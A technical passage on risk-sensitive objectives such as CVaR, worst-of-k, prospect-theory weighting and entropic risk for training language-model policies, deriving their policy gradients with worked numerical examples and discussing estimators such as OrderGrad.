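| Best-of-2 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 0.3125 | 0.4375 | 1.375 |
| Wang transform, $\kappa=0.5$ | 0.431 | 0.261 | 0.188 | 0.120 | −1.17 |
| Range value-at-risk, 0.25 to 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Inverse-S, $\eta=0.71$ | 0.361 | 0.178 | 0.168 | 0.293 | −0.40 |

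CVaR averages over the worst 40% of outcomes. The reward of −4 accounts for 25 of those 40 percentage points and the reward of 0 for the other 15, so their weights are 62.5% and 37.5%. For worst-of-2, there are 16 equally likely pairs of draws, and the lower reward is −4 in seven of them, 0 in five, 1 in three and 3 in one. The values of worst-of-2 and best-of-2 differ only in sign here because the lower and higher rewards in a pair add up to the sum of the two draws, whose expected value is twice the mean, and the mean is zero.

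A $g$ that jumps needs more care because it has no slope at the jump. Value-at-risk at 0.25 is −4 if $g$ equals 1 only above 0.75, and 0 if $g$ also equals 1 at 0.75. Any number from −4 to 0 splits the worst quarter from the rest, and the two versions of $g$ give opposite ends of this gap. Liu, Liu and Wei (2026) give the general rule in *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A left-continuous $g$ gives the lower quantile and a right-continuous $g$ gives the upper one, and the choice makes no difference if the quantile function has no gaps. The quantile function of a batch of sampled rewards always has gaps unless the rewards are all equal.

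### Why a convex distortion is risk-averse

A convex $g$ gets steeper as $s$ increases, so the weight $g'(1-u)$ falls as $u$ rises and bad outcomes count for more than good ones. A convex $g$ also lies on or below the line $g(s)=s$, so the measure never exceeds the mean. A concave $g$ reverses both effects and is risk-seeking. Value-at-risk, range value-at-risk and the inverse-S weighting are neither convex nor concave, apart from special cases such as a range that starts at 0, which gives CVaR.

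*Risk-insurance parity* (Côté, Wang and Wu, 2025) distinguishes two definitions of risk aversion. An agent is weakly risk-averse if it prefers receiving a gamble's mean for certain to taking the gamble, and strongly risk-averse if it also dislikes any change that spreads outcomes further apart without altering their mean. The two are equivalent under expected utility theory, but in Yaari's theory weak aversion requires only $g(s)\le s$, while strong aversion requires a convex $g$.

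For instance, suppose $g$ gives weights of 0.4, 0.4, 0 and 0.2 to the four quarters of the distribution, from worst to best. It lies on or below the line, and it values the four-reward policy at −1. Lowering the reward of 1 to 0 and raising the reward of 3 to 4 spreads the rewards out more and keeps the mean at zero. The value nevertheless rises to −0.8, so a developer who used this $g$ to discourage variable responses would sometimes encourage them.

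Many papers state the opposite rule, that a concave distortion is the cautious one. They either measure costs instead of rewards or distort the probability of falling below a level instead of exceeding it. Either change replaces $g$ with its dual,

$$\bar g(s) = 1-g(1-s),$$

which is concave whenever $g$ is convex. Worst-of-$k$ and best-of-$k$ are duals of each other. Wang and Ziegel use losses, so their cautious distortions are concave. *Dual Moments and Risk Attitudes* (2016) distorts the probability of falling below a level, so that concavity means risk aversion for distortions just as it does for utility functions. *RiskQ* (2023), a paper on reinforcement learning with several agents, writes the distortion for CVaR as $\min(s/\alpha, 1)$, the dual of the function in the table above.

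Mixing the conventions for rewards and losses easily leads to mistakes. Vijayan and Prashanth maximise a measure of reward and distort the probability of exceeding each level, as in this section's definition, but they also repeat the statement from the literature on losses that a concave $g$ gives a coherent measure. All five families of distortion functions they list are concave. One of them is $1-(1-s)^r$ with $r\ge 2$, which is best-of-2 when $r=2$, so maximising the resulting measure favours policies with more variable rewards. Their gradient formula is valid for both convex and concave functions, and using the dual of each listed function in it would favour a cautious policy.

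### What coherence adds

Coherence is a set of four requirements that mathematicians proposed for measures of financial risk. For rewards they read as follows:

- **Monotonicity:** if $X\le Y$ in every case, then $\rho(X)\le\rho(Y)$.
- **Translation:** $\rho(X+c)=\rho(X)+c$ for any constant $c$.
- **Scaling:** $\rho(cX)=c\,\rho(X)$ for any positive $c$.
- **Superadditivity:** $\rho(X+Y)\ge\rho(X)+\rho(Y)$.

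Every distortion measure satisfies the requirements on monotonicity, translation and scaling, whatever the shape of $g$. Because of translation, the arbitrary constant that Bradley-Terry training leaves in each prompt's rewards does not change how a distortion measure applied within one prompt ranks policies, as was true of CVaR. Because of scaling, if annotators become more consistent and all reward gaps double, the measure still ranks policies the same way, at least without a KL penalty.

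Superadditivity holds only if $g$ is convex. *Systemic Risk* (2019) credits this result to Wirch and Hardy and states it for losses, with "concave" in place of "convex". Superadditivity matters when a reward is the sum of several scores. Suppose a response gets one score for accuracy and another for safety, and each is −5 with probability 0.08 and 0 otherwise, independently of the other. Value-at-risk at 0.1 is 0 for each score, because each fails less than 10% of the time. But at least one score fails 15.4% of the time, so value-at-risk for the total is −5, a risk that checking each score separately would miss. CVaR at 0.1 is −4 for each score, which sums to −8, and −5.32 for the total. With any coherent measure, the sum of the separate values is a lower bound on the value of the total.

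The inequality becomes an equality when a response with a higher accuracy score never has a lower safety score, because the quantiles of the two scores then add. This property is called comonotonic additivity. Wang and Ziegel show that for bounded outcomes a measure is a distortion risk measure exactly when it has this property, depends only on the distribution of outcomes, and meets the monotonicity and translation requirements. Comonotonic additivity plays the same role for numerical measures as Yaari's axiom on averaging payments rank by rank does for preferences.

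By a theorem of Shigeo Kusuoka, which Wang and Ziegel cite, every coherent measure that depends only on the reward distribution is the lowest value given by some class of convex distortions. The convex distortions in the table are averages of CVaRs at different levels. For example, worst-of-2 is $\int_0^1 2\alpha\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\,d\alpha$. The quantile at $u$ enters the CVaR at every level $\alpha$ above $u$ with weight $1/\alpha$, so its total weight is $\int_u^1 2\alpha\cdot\frac{1}{\alpha}\,d\alpha = 2(1-u)$, the same as in worst-of-2.

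A coherent measure may still be hard to learn from samples. A measure is elicitable if it is the prediction that minimises the expected value of some loss function, as the mean does for squared error. Wang and Ziegel give a short proof that the mean and the quantiles are the only elicitable distortion measures. A network can therefore learn to predict the 0.1 quantile of a prompt's rewards by minimising a suitable loss, but no loss on a single predicted number can train it to predict CVaR. This helps to explain why a method for optimising CVaR may train a network to predict the tail threshold, which is a quantile, and then use the rewards below it.

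### Probability weighting in prospect theory

The inverse-S weighting comes from cumulative prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people choose between gambles. Lepel and Barakat (2024), in *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning*, list the theory's three parts: a reference point that separates gains from losses, a utility function for each side, and a function $w$ that distorts probabilities.

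The distortion raises small probabilities and lowers large ones. At $\eta=0.71$, it turns 0.01 into 0.036 and 0.99 into 0.951. If $w$ serves as the $g$ of a distortion measure, both ends of the reward distribution gain weight and the middle loses it, as the last row of the worked example shows. The resulting policy would be averse to rare disasters and attracted to rare successes. *Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Prashanth, Jie and colleagues, 2015) mentions an alternative by Drazen Prelec, $w(p)=\exp(-(-\ln p)^\eta)$, with the same inverse-S shape.

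Full prospect theory applies the distortion to gains and losses separately. With reference point $x_0$, gain $G=\max\{R-x_0,0\}$ and loss $L=\max\{x_0-R,0\}$, the value is

$$\int_0^\infty w_+\big(P(U_+(G)>z)\big)\,dz - \int_0^\infty w_-\big(P(U_-(L)>z)\big)\,dz.$$

For the four-reward policy with $x_0=0$, linear utilities and $\eta=0.71$ for both gains and losses, the gains contribute $w(0.5)+2w(0.25)=1.05$ and the loss of 4 contributes $-4w(0.25)=-1.17$, for a total of −0.13. Lepel and Barakat give $U_+(y)=y^{0.88}$ and $U_-(y)=2.25\,y^{0.88}$ as common choices. With these utilities, the value falls to −1.29, mostly because of the factor of 2.25 on losses.

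Adding a constant to every reward shifts a distortion measure by exactly that constant, but it can shift this value by a different amount because gains and losses are measured from a reference point. If 4 is added to all four rewards, the former loss becomes zero and every other outcome becomes a gain. With linear utilities, the value rises from −0.13 to 3.60, an increase of 3.73 instead of 4. Two reward models that fit the annotators' choices equally well could therefore lead to different assessments of the same policy, unless $x_0$ shifts by the same constant.

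Estimation is harder too, because the slope of the inverse-S curve is infinite at both ends. For such weight functions, the number of samples required by Prashanth and colleagues' bound grows as $\varepsilon^{-2/\eta}$ for an error of $\varepsilon$, instead of the usual $\varepsilon^{-2}$. At $\eta=0.71$, halving the error then takes about seven times as many samples, rather than four times as many.

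There is also little evidence that the weighting improves training. *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018) tested several distortions on agents trained to play Atari games. The inverse-S weighting, with its parameter set to 0.71, performed almost indistinguishably from the mean, while the risk-averse Wang and CVaR settings improved on the mean. Video games are very different from text, so these results may not carry over. Prospect theory was also meant to predict human choices, so it gives good reason to expect annotators to overweight rare events but only weak reason to train a policy to do the same.

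### The entropic risk measure

A distortion measure changes probabilities and leaves rewards as they are. The entropic risk measure does the opposite:

$$\mathcal{E}_\lambda(R) = -\frac{1}{\lambda}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\lambda R}\big].$$

A positive $\lambda$ makes it risk-averse, since the exponential gives more weight to low rewards, and a negative $\lambda$ makes it risk-seeking. *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* (Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues, 2025) applies the same formula to costs, which swaps the two labels.

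Expanding the exponential and the logarithm for small $\lambda$ gives

$$\mathcal{E}_\lambda(R) = \mathbb{E}[R] - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(R) + O(\lambda^2).$$

The four-reward policy has a variance of $(16+0+1+9)/4 = 6.5$. At $\lambda=0.1$ the approximation gives −0.325 and the exact value is −0.338.

The measure also has a dual form, as a worst case over other distributions. Let $p$ be the distribution of responses under the policy and $q$ any alternative. Then

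$$\mathcal{E}_\lambda(R) = \min_q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_q[R] + \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\Big\}, \qquad \lambda>0.$$

The minimisation favours distributions with low rewards but penalises moving away from $p$. The proof follows the derivation of the optimal policy with the signs changed. Multiplying each probability in $p$ by $e^{-\lambda R}$ and rescaling gives the minimising distribution $q^*$.

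At $\lambda=0.5$, $q^*$ gives the rewards −4, 0, 1 and 3 probabilities of 0.802, 0.108, 0.066 and 0.024. The average reward is then −3.07 and the KL penalty is 1.40, for a total of −1.67. Unlike the weights of a distortion measure, these probabilities depend on the size of each reward as well as its rank. If the worst reward drops from −4 to −8, worst-of-2 still gives it a weight of 0.4375, but its probability under $q^*$ rises to 0.968. A single badly wrong score can therefore dominate the entropic measure.

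For negative $\lambda$ the minimum becomes a maximum. If $p$ is the reference policy and $\lambda=-1/\beta$, the measure equals $\beta\log Z(x)$, the highest value that the standard KL-penalised objective can reach on a prompt $x$. In this sense ordinary preference training assigns the reference policy a risk-seeking value, because the value depends on how much probability that policy gives to high-reward responses that training can amplify. The objective is still risk-neutral about the trained policy's own rewards.

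The entropic measure ranks policies exactly as the average of the utility $-e^{-\lambda R}$ does. It therefore obeys the independence axiom and avoids the changes of plan that the Allais gambles illustrate, and applying it at every token gives the same value as applying it once to the finished response. It is also additive over independent rewards, $\mathcal{E}_\lambda(X+Z)=\mathcal{E}_\lambda(X)+\mathcal{E}_\lambda(Z)$, so adding the same independent noise to two policies' rewards never reverses their order. *Additive consistency of risk measures and its application to risk-averse routing* (2013) proves that the mean is the only distortion measure that always preserves order in this way. Worst-of-2, for example, prefers a certain reward of −0.45 to a fair coin flip between −1 and 1, which it values at −0.5. Adding another independent flip of that coin to both changes the values to −0.95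 and −0.75, which reverses the preference.

The entropic risk measure, however, depends on the unit of reward. Doubling every reward has the same effect on its ranking of policies as doubling $\lambda$. For the four-reward policy at $\lambda=0.5$, doubling the rewards lowers the entropic value from −1.67 to −5.28, more than tripling its magnitude. A developer therefore has to choose $\lambda$ again for each new reward model, whereas a CVaR level of 0.1 always refers to the worst tenth of outcomes.

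### Mean minus variance

Stopping the expansion at its second term gives the mean-variance objective, $\mathbb{E}[R]-\frac{\lambda}{2}\mathrm{Var}(R)$, which penalises variation both above and below the mean. For example, a policy whose reward is 0 nine times in ten and 10 otherwise never does worse than a policy that always gets 0. Its reward has a mean of 1 and a variance of 9, so at $\lambda=0.5$ its mean-variance value is −1.25, which ranks it below the policy that always gets 0. At $\lambda=2$ the mean-variance value of the four-reward policy is −6.5, which is below the policy's worst reward. The entropic measure, at −3.31, stays within the range of possible rewards.

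One can penalise spread without this defect. The expected lower of two draws equals the mean minus half the expected gap between them:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min(R,R')\big] = \mathbb{E}[R] - \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,|R-R'|.$$

The half-gap is called the Gini deviation. *Robust distortion riskmetrics under Wasserstein ambiguity* (Liu, Wang and Wang, 2026) includes such deviations in a wider class that allows $g$ to fall as well as rise. For the four-reward policy, the half-gap is 1.375, and subtracting it from the mean reward again gives the worst-of-2 value. For the policy that sometimes gets 10, the half-gap is 0.9 and worst-of-2 is 0.1, so worst-of-2 ranks this policy above the one that always gets 0.

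## How a distortion changes the gradient

Training a policy on worst-of-2 or CVaR requires the gradient of that measure with respect to the policy's parameters. For the mean, this is the ordinary policy gradient, which averages each response's reward times the gradient of its log-probability. The gradient of a distortion measure has the same form, with a transformed reward $h(r)$ in place of $r$.

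### The transformed reward

Fix a prompt and let $m$ be a number that no reward falls below, so that

$$\rho_g(R) = m + \int_m^\infty g\big(P(R>t)\big)\,dt.$$

The parameters affect this value only through the probabilities $P(R>t)$. Each of these is an average, over the policy's responses, of a quantity that equals 1 if the reward exceeds $t$ and 0 otherwise. The identity behind the ordinary policy gradient therefore applies to it:

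$$\nabla_\theta P(R>t) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\mathbf{1}\{r(x,y)>t\}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

By the chain rule, the gradient of the measure is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\rho_g = \int_m^\infty g'\big(P(R>t)\big)\,\nabla_\theta P(R>t)\,dt = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[h(r(x,y))\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],$$

where, with $F$ the cumulative distribution function of the policy's own rewards on this prompt,

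$$h(r) = \int_m^{r} g'\big(1-F(t)\big)\,dt, \qquad h'(r) = g'\big(1-F(r)\big).$$

The last step swaps the order of the integral and the average. For a response with reward $r$, the indicator is 1 at levels below $r$ and 0 above, so the integral stops at $r$. Vijayan and Prashanth prove an equivalent formula, $-\int g'(1-F(t))\,\nabla F(t)\,dt$, as a policy gradient theorem for distortion measures.

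The slope of $h$ at $r$ is how much a small gain in reward counts at that point of the distribution. It equals $g'(1-u)$, the weight the measure puts on the quantile $u=F(r)$. For the mean, the slope is 1 everywhere and $h(r)=r-m$. Since $g$ never decreases, neither does $h$, so a higher-reward response never gets a smaller multiplier than a lower-reward one. Because $h$ depends only on differences between rewards, the arbitrary constant in each prompt's Bradley-Terry rewards cancels here too.

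As with the mean objective, subtracting a baseline does not change the expected gradient, and the natural baseline is the average of $h$ over the policy's responses. The KL penalty stays outside the transformation, so the full multiplier is $h(r)-\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Code that subtracts the penalty from the reward before computing $F$ and $h$ applies the risk measure to penalised rewards, which is a different objective.

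### Advantages for the four-reward policy

For the policy with equally likely rewards of −4, 0, 1 and 3, $h$ has three straight pieces, on which the probability that the reward exceeds $t$ is 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. For worst-of-2, $g'(s)=2s$, so the pieces have slopes of 1.5, 1 and 0.5. Their lengths are 4, 1 and 2, so $h$ starts at 0 and rises by 6, 1 and 1, which gives values of 0, 6, 7 and 8 at the four rewards. Subtracting their average, 5.25, gives the advantages in the table.

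| Measure | Slope of $h$ from −4 to 0 | From 0 to 1 | From 1 to 3 | Advantages of −4, 0, 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1 | 1 | −4, 0, 1, 3 |
| CVaR at 0.4 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | −7.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 |
| Worst-of-2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −5.25, 0.75, 1.75, 2.75 |
| Best-of-2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | −2.75, −0.75, 0.25, 3.25 |

The difference between two advantages is the rate at which the measure rises when probability moves from one response to the other. For worst-of-2, the advantages of the responses at 3 and −4 differ by 8, so moving 0.01 of probability from the response at −4 to the one at 3 should raise the measure by about 0.08. The exact change is from −1.375 to −1.294.

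CVaR gives the responses at 0, 1 and 3 the same advantage, because the worst 40% of outcomes ends at 0 and $h$ is flat from there on. Training with CVaR therefore makes the response at −4 rarer but does not favour the response at 3 over the one at 1. Worst-of-2 also puts the most weight on the response at −4, but it gives the response at 3 a larger advantage than the one at 1. The difference is half what it is under the mean.

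A flat stretch in the distortion can be useful. *RiskPO* (2025) describes a method for training language models on problems with checkable answers, using a quantile-based objective that emphasises the left tail, where the hard problems lie, and clips the gradient from problems the model has already learned. This is meant to slow the loss of variety that occurs when training keeps reinforcing responses that are already likely and well rewarded.

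Best-of-2 training discourages the response with reward 0, which has zero advantage under the mean. If one of two draws has reward 0, the better of the two averages (0 + 0 + 1 + 3)/4 = 1, while the better of two fresh draws averages 1.375. Including the response with reward 0 therefore lowers the average by 0.375. Either draw could be that response, so its advantage is twice that, −0.75. When a system keeps the better of two answers, training reinforces a response only if its reward exceeds a threshold that is higher than the policy's average.

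Multiplying each reward by its weight in the weighted-average form of a distortion measure gives the wrong gradient. This method treats the weights as fixed, but they depend on rank, and a change in the response probabilities changes the ranks. In worst-of-2, the four rewards of −4, 0, 1 and 3 have 1.75, 1.25, 0.75 and 0.25 times the weight that they have in the mean. The products are −7, 0, 0.75 and 0.75, so the responses with rewards of 1 and 3 would get equal advantages. If we add 10 to every reward, the products become 10.5, 12.5, 8.25 and 3.25. After centring, the worst response has an advantage of 1.875 and the best has one of −5.375, so training would make the policy worse.

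For the same reason, $h$ changes during training. Suppose training under CVaR at 0.4 has reduced the probability of the response at −4 to 0.1, and the responses at 0, 1 and 3 now have probabilities of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.4. The worst 40% of outcomes now extends up to the response at 1. The slopes of $h$ become 2.5, 2.5 and 0, and the advantages become −10.625, −0.625, 1.875 and 1.875. The mediocre response at 0, which training was reinforcing before, now loses probability. A fixed reshaping of the rewards could not reproduce this, since no one knows in advance where the threshold will lie. The changes in $h$ also complicate PPO, because its second network would have to predict an average of $h$ while $h$ changes.

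### Measures outside the smooth case

The derivation works only if $g$ is differentiable at any value that $P(R>t)$ takes over a whole interval of rewards $t$. For CVaR at 0.25, $g$ has a corner at 0.75, which is the probability that the four-reward policy's reward exceeds −4. Making the worst response slightly rarer raises this CVaR at a rate of 16 per unit of probability, but making it slightly more common leaves the CVaR at −4, so the gradient does not exist. With continuous rewards, this problem disappears because $P(R>t)$ equals 0.75 at only one reward level.

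A jump in $g$, as in value-at-risk, causes more trouble. For value-at-risk, $h$ is 0 below the quantile and $1/f$ above it, where $f$ is the probability density of rewards at the quantile. Training therefore ignores differences between responses on the same side of the quantile. The density is hard to estimate from a small batch, and for discrete rewards it does not exist. In the four-reward example, value-at-risk at 0.4 stays at 0 under any small change of the policy, so its gradient is zero.

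The gradient also equals a weighted average of the gradients of the quantiles, $\int_0^1 \nabla Q(1-u)\,dg(u)$. Some simulation methods compute it from a dense grid of quantiles and their gradients. *Estimation, Sensitivity Analysis, and Optimization of Distortion Risk Measures via Simulation* (2026) shows that its estimator needs quantile gradients only where $g$ jumps, which happens for value-at-risk but not for CVaR.

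The entropic risk measure has a transformed reward too, although it is not a distortion measure. Differentiating it gives

$$h(r) = -\frac{e^{-\lambda r}}{\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[e^{-\lambda R}]}, \qquad h'(r) = \frac{e^{-\lambda r}}{\mathbb{E}[e^{-\lambda R}]}.$$

At $\lambda=0.5$, the four advantages are −4.41, 1.13, 1.47 and 1.81. If the objective is instead the mean minus $\lambda/2$ times the variance, the transformed reward is $r-\frac{\lambda}{2}(r-\mu)^2$, where $\mu$ is the mean reward. This transformed reward falls as $r$ rises above $\mu+1/\lambda$. At $\lambda=2$, the advantages are −13.5, 6.5, 6.5 and 0.5, so training reinforces the responses with rewards 0 and 1 far more than the response with reward 3.

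Vijayan and Prashanth (2022), in *A policy gradient approach for optimization of smooth risk measures*, point out that the variance is awkward for the usual policy gradient when rewards accrue step by step, because the formula then involves the gradient of the expected return from every state. They instead shift all the parameters slightly in a random direction and then in the opposite direction, estimate the risk measure for both shifted policies, and use the difference to estimate the gradient. Averaging over $n$ directions with $m$ episodes (complete runs) per policy takes $2mn$ episodes per update. The method works for any smooth measure, but each difference gives information about only one direction, and a language model has billions of parameters. The method is unnecessary when a response receives a single score at the end, because the transformed reward is then available directly.

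### Plugging in the sampled distribution

In practice, $F$ is unknown and has to be estimated from a batch of responses. Vijayan and Prashanth's paper on distortion measures estimates $F(t)$ as the share of sampled rewards at or below $t$. If the $m$ sampled rewards are sorted as $R_{(1)}\le\dots\le R_{(m)}$, the estimated slope of $h$ between $R_{(i)}$ and $R_{(i+1)}$ is $g'(1-i/m)$. The estimate of $h$ is therefore a sum of gaps between neighbouring rewards, each multiplied by the slope of $h$ over that gap.

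Their formula adds these products from the top down. The multiplier for the $j$-th lowest response is

$$-\sum_{i=j}^{m-1}\big(R_{(i+1)}-R_{(i)}\big)\,g'\!\left(1-\tfrac{i}{m}\right) \;-\; \big(M-R_{(m)}\big)\,g'(0),$$

where $M$ is an upper limit on the reward. For a batch with one response at each of −4, 0, 1 and 3, worst-of-2 gives −8, −2, −1 and 0. Subtracting the batch average gives exactly the advantages in the table above. For best-of-2 with $M=10$, the multipliers are −20, −18, −17 and −14, so every response gets a strong push down and the signal lies in the small differences. The term with $M$ is the same for all responses, and centring removes it. This helps with learned reward models, which have no natural upper limit.

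The estimator is biased because, as Vijayan and Prashanth explain, the slope at an estimated probability does not, on average, equal the slope at the true one. Using the same batch to estimate both $F$ and its gradient is another source of bias, because each response helps determine its own rank, as though a fraction $1/m$ of its comparisons were with itself.

For two-draw measures we can compute the effect exactly by averaging over pairs of responses:

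$$\mathbb{E}\big[\widehat{\nabla}\,\text{worst-of-2}\big] = \Big(1-\frac1m\Big)\nabla\,\text{worst-of-2},$$

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\widehat{\nabla}\,\text{best-of-2}\big] = \Big(1-\frac1m\Big)\nabla\,\text{best-of-2} + \frac{2}{m}\,\nabla\,\text{mean}.$$

The bias only shortens the step for worst-of-2, but for best-of-2 it also mixes in some of the ordinary objective. With four responses, the expected best-of-2 update is 0.75 times the correct gradient plus 0.5 times the gradient of the mean, which raises the expected advantage of the response at 1 from 0.25 to 0.69. With 64 responses, the weight on the gradient of the mean falls to about 0.03.

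Vijayan and Prashanth bound the mean squared error by a constant divided by $m$, provided that $g'$ and its slope are bounded. Worst-of-$k$ and best-of-$k$ meet this condition for whole numbers $k$. CVaR fails it because of its corner, value-at-risk because of its jump, and the inverse-S weighting because of its infinite slope at both ends. The constant grows with the square of the longest episode's length, so the bound is more useful for showing how quickly the error falls as $m$ grows than for choosing how many responses to sample. They use the bound to show that with $N$ updates of about $\sqrt{N}$ episodes each, the expected squared gradient falls at a rate of $1/\sqrt{N}$. This guarantees an approximately stationary point, which need not be the best policy.

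When the episodes come from a different policy, the estimate of $F$ weights each episode by the ratio of its probabilities under the two policies. These weights can push the estimate above 1, so it is capped there. A mild form of this mismatch occurs in language model training when several updates use one batch of responses, because the policy changes after the first update.

### Unbiased gradients from subsets of a batch

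Parmas, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Order-Grad*, avoid the bias by changing the target. Their method, OrderGrad, starts from a fixed number of draws $k$ and a weight $w_j$ for each rank. The objective is the expected weighted sum of the sorted rewards,

$$J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j R_{(j:k)}\Big], \qquad R_{(1:k)}\le\dots\le R_{(k:k)}.$$

Putting all the weight on the lowest rank gives worst-of-$k$, putting it all on the highest gives best-of-$k$, and equal weights give the mean. When $k = 10$, a weight of 1/2 on each of the two lowest ranks approximates CVaR at 0.2.

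The gradient of $J$ is the expected product of the weighted sum and the summed log-probability gradients of all $k$ draws. The draws are interchangeable, so this equals $k$ times the contribution of one draw. A response's exact advantage is therefore $k$ times the difference between the expected weighted sum when one draw is fixed to that response and the expected weighted sum when all draws are fresh. The argument above about best-of-2 and the mediocre response is a special case of this formula.

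With a batch of $N$ responses, where $N$ is larger than $k$, OrderGrad estimates both expectations by going through subsets. The include-one value $q_i$ is the average weighted sum over all subsets of size $k$ that contain response $i$. The leave-one-out baseline $v^{(-i)}$ is the average over all subsets of size $k$ that omit it. The gradient estimate is

$$\hat g = \frac{k}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(q_i - v^{(-i)}\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x).$$

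The factor $k$ accounts for the interchangeable draws, and $1/N$ turns the sum into an average. The baseline omits response $i$ because a baseline that depended on it would change the expected gradient.

Suppose the objective is best-of-2 and a batch of four responses has rewards −4, 0, 1 and 3. The response with reward 0 can pair with the responses at −4, 1 and 3, and the higher rewards in these pairs are 0, 1 and 3, which average 1.33. The three pairs that exclude it have higher rewards of 1, 3 and 3, which average 2.33.

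| Reward | Include-one value | Leave-one-out baseline | Difference times $k=2$ | Exact advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.33 | 2.33 | −2 | −2.75 |
| 0 | 1.33 | 2.33 | −2 | −0.75 |
| 1 | 1.67 | 2 | −0.67 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.67 | 4.67 | 3.25 |

The estimates differ noticeably from the exact advantages, and the estimate for the response at 1 even has the wrong sign, although the batch matches the policy's distribution exactly. Unbiasedness only means that the errors average out over many batches. Binomial coefficients give the weight of each sorted reward, so there is no need to list the subsets. After one sort, the calculation takes a single pass through the batch, and Parmas and colleagues measured a run time of about a millisecond for batches of around 10,000.

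The proof by Parmas and colleagues covers any fixed $k$, rank weights and batch size above $k$, with independent samples from the current policy, and it allows tied rewards. It does not cover PPO's clipping, data from an older policy or division by the group's standard deviation, and it does not correct for errors in the reward model. In their experiments with language models, the main objective averaged the top two of four draws. They sampled eight responses per problem, divided the advantages by the standard deviation and used clipping. They describe the last two steps as practical stabilisers outside the theory.

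The estimator is also unbiased only for the $k$-draw objective, which may differ from the measure that the developer wants. The expected $j$-th lowest of $k$ rewards is an average of quantiles, weighted by a beta distribution with mean $j/(k+1)$. True CVaR at 0.2 puts a weight of 5 on every quantile up to 0.2 and none above it. The average of the two lowest of ten rewards also starts with a weight of 5, but the weight falls to 2.2 at the 0.2 quantile and is still 0.35 at the 0.4 quantile. Increasing $k$ while still averaging the lowest fifth of the rewards makes the drop around 0.2 steeper.

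Parmas and colleagues tested how a sharper edge affects gradient estimates on a problem where the exact gradient is known. They drew $x$ from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and variance 1, set the reward to $-x^2$, and compared their estimates with the exact gradient of the 20% CVaR with respect to the mean of $x$. As $k$ grew, the estimates came closer to the CVaR gradient on average but varied more from batch to batch. A larger batch reduces the variation, but generating responses from a language model takes a lot of compute. With eight responses per prompt, $k$ can be at most 7, and the lowest of seven draws lies on average at the 0.125 quantile, so no choice of rank weights would isolate the worst 1%.

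Parmas and colleagues tested the gradient on a simulated trading problem in which a policy divided its wealth between a high-yield asset, a hedge, a balanced asset and a little cash. In 10% of training episodes, a disaster cut the value of the high-yield asset by 50% to 70%. They trained one policy on the mean of log wealth and another on the worst 20% of episodes, with $k=128$ and batches of 256, and tested both with disasters in 35% of episodes. The policy trained on the mean held 70.2% of its wealth in the high-yield asset, returned 14.6% on average and lost money in 35.3% of runs. The policy trained on the lower tail held 16.0% in that asset, returned 10.7% on average and lost money in 0.47% of runs. The problem is deliberately simple, and the batches are far larger than the groups of responses common in language model training.

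### Why CVaR gradients are noisy

For CVaR, the transformed reward is $\min(r,q)/\alpha$ plus a constant, where $q$ is the quantile at level $\alpha$. Taking $q/\alpha$ as the baseline gives a well-known formula:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\mathbf{1}\{r\le q\}\,(r-q)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

*Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures* (Tamar, Chow and colleagues, 2015) derives the formula from the fact that a coherent measure is a worst-case average over a set of reweighted distributions. For CVaR, a reweighting can multiply each response's probability by at most $1/\alpha$. The proof also covers discrete rewards, which earlier work did not. To use the formula, one estimates $q$ from the batch or trains a network to predict it.

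Only about $\alpha N$ of the $N$ responses in a batch have non-zero terms in this formula. At $\alpha=0.1$, a group of 64 responses has about six in the tail, and a group of eight has fewer than one on average. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) derives an effective sample size of exactly $\alpha N$. The factor $1/\alpha$ offsets the rarity of tail events, so a smaller $\alpha$ does not by itself shrink the true gradient, but it leaves fewer samples to estimate it. Estimating the gradient of CVaR at 0.1 as precisely as the gradient of the mean can therefore take roughly ten times as many responses.

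A better baseline recovers part of the loss. In the four-reward example, the formula uses the threshold as the baseline and multiplies the log-probability gradients by −10, 0, 0 and 0. The centred advantages, which use the average of $h$ as the baseline, are −7.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 2.5. Both give the same expected gradient, but if the policy is a softmax over one adjustable score per response, a single-draw estimate has 1.5 times as much variance with the threshold as with the average. Centring makes use of the responses above the threshold, but gives them all the same weight, however far above it they lie.

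*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) describes two further consequences. Only bad outcomes contribute to the gradient, so the policy does not learn from its successes, which earlier work called "blindness to success". The gradient also vanishes if all outcomes in the worst tenth have the same reward, because $r-q$ is then zero for each of them. This can easily happen early in training, when a policy fails so often that every outcome in the tail is a complete failure. It is especially likely when rewards are only 0 or 1.

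### Adding quantile gradients

Luo and Delage's remedy rests on the identity that CVaR is the average of the quantiles below $\alpha$. They maximise

$$(1-\omega)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) + \omega\,\mathbb{E}_{b\sim U[0,\alpha]}\big[Q(b)\big], \qquad 0<\omega<1,$$

where $b$ is a quantile level drawn uniformly between 0 and $\alpha$. Both terms have the same value for every policy, so the objective is still CVaR. The benefit comes from estimating their gradients in different ways.

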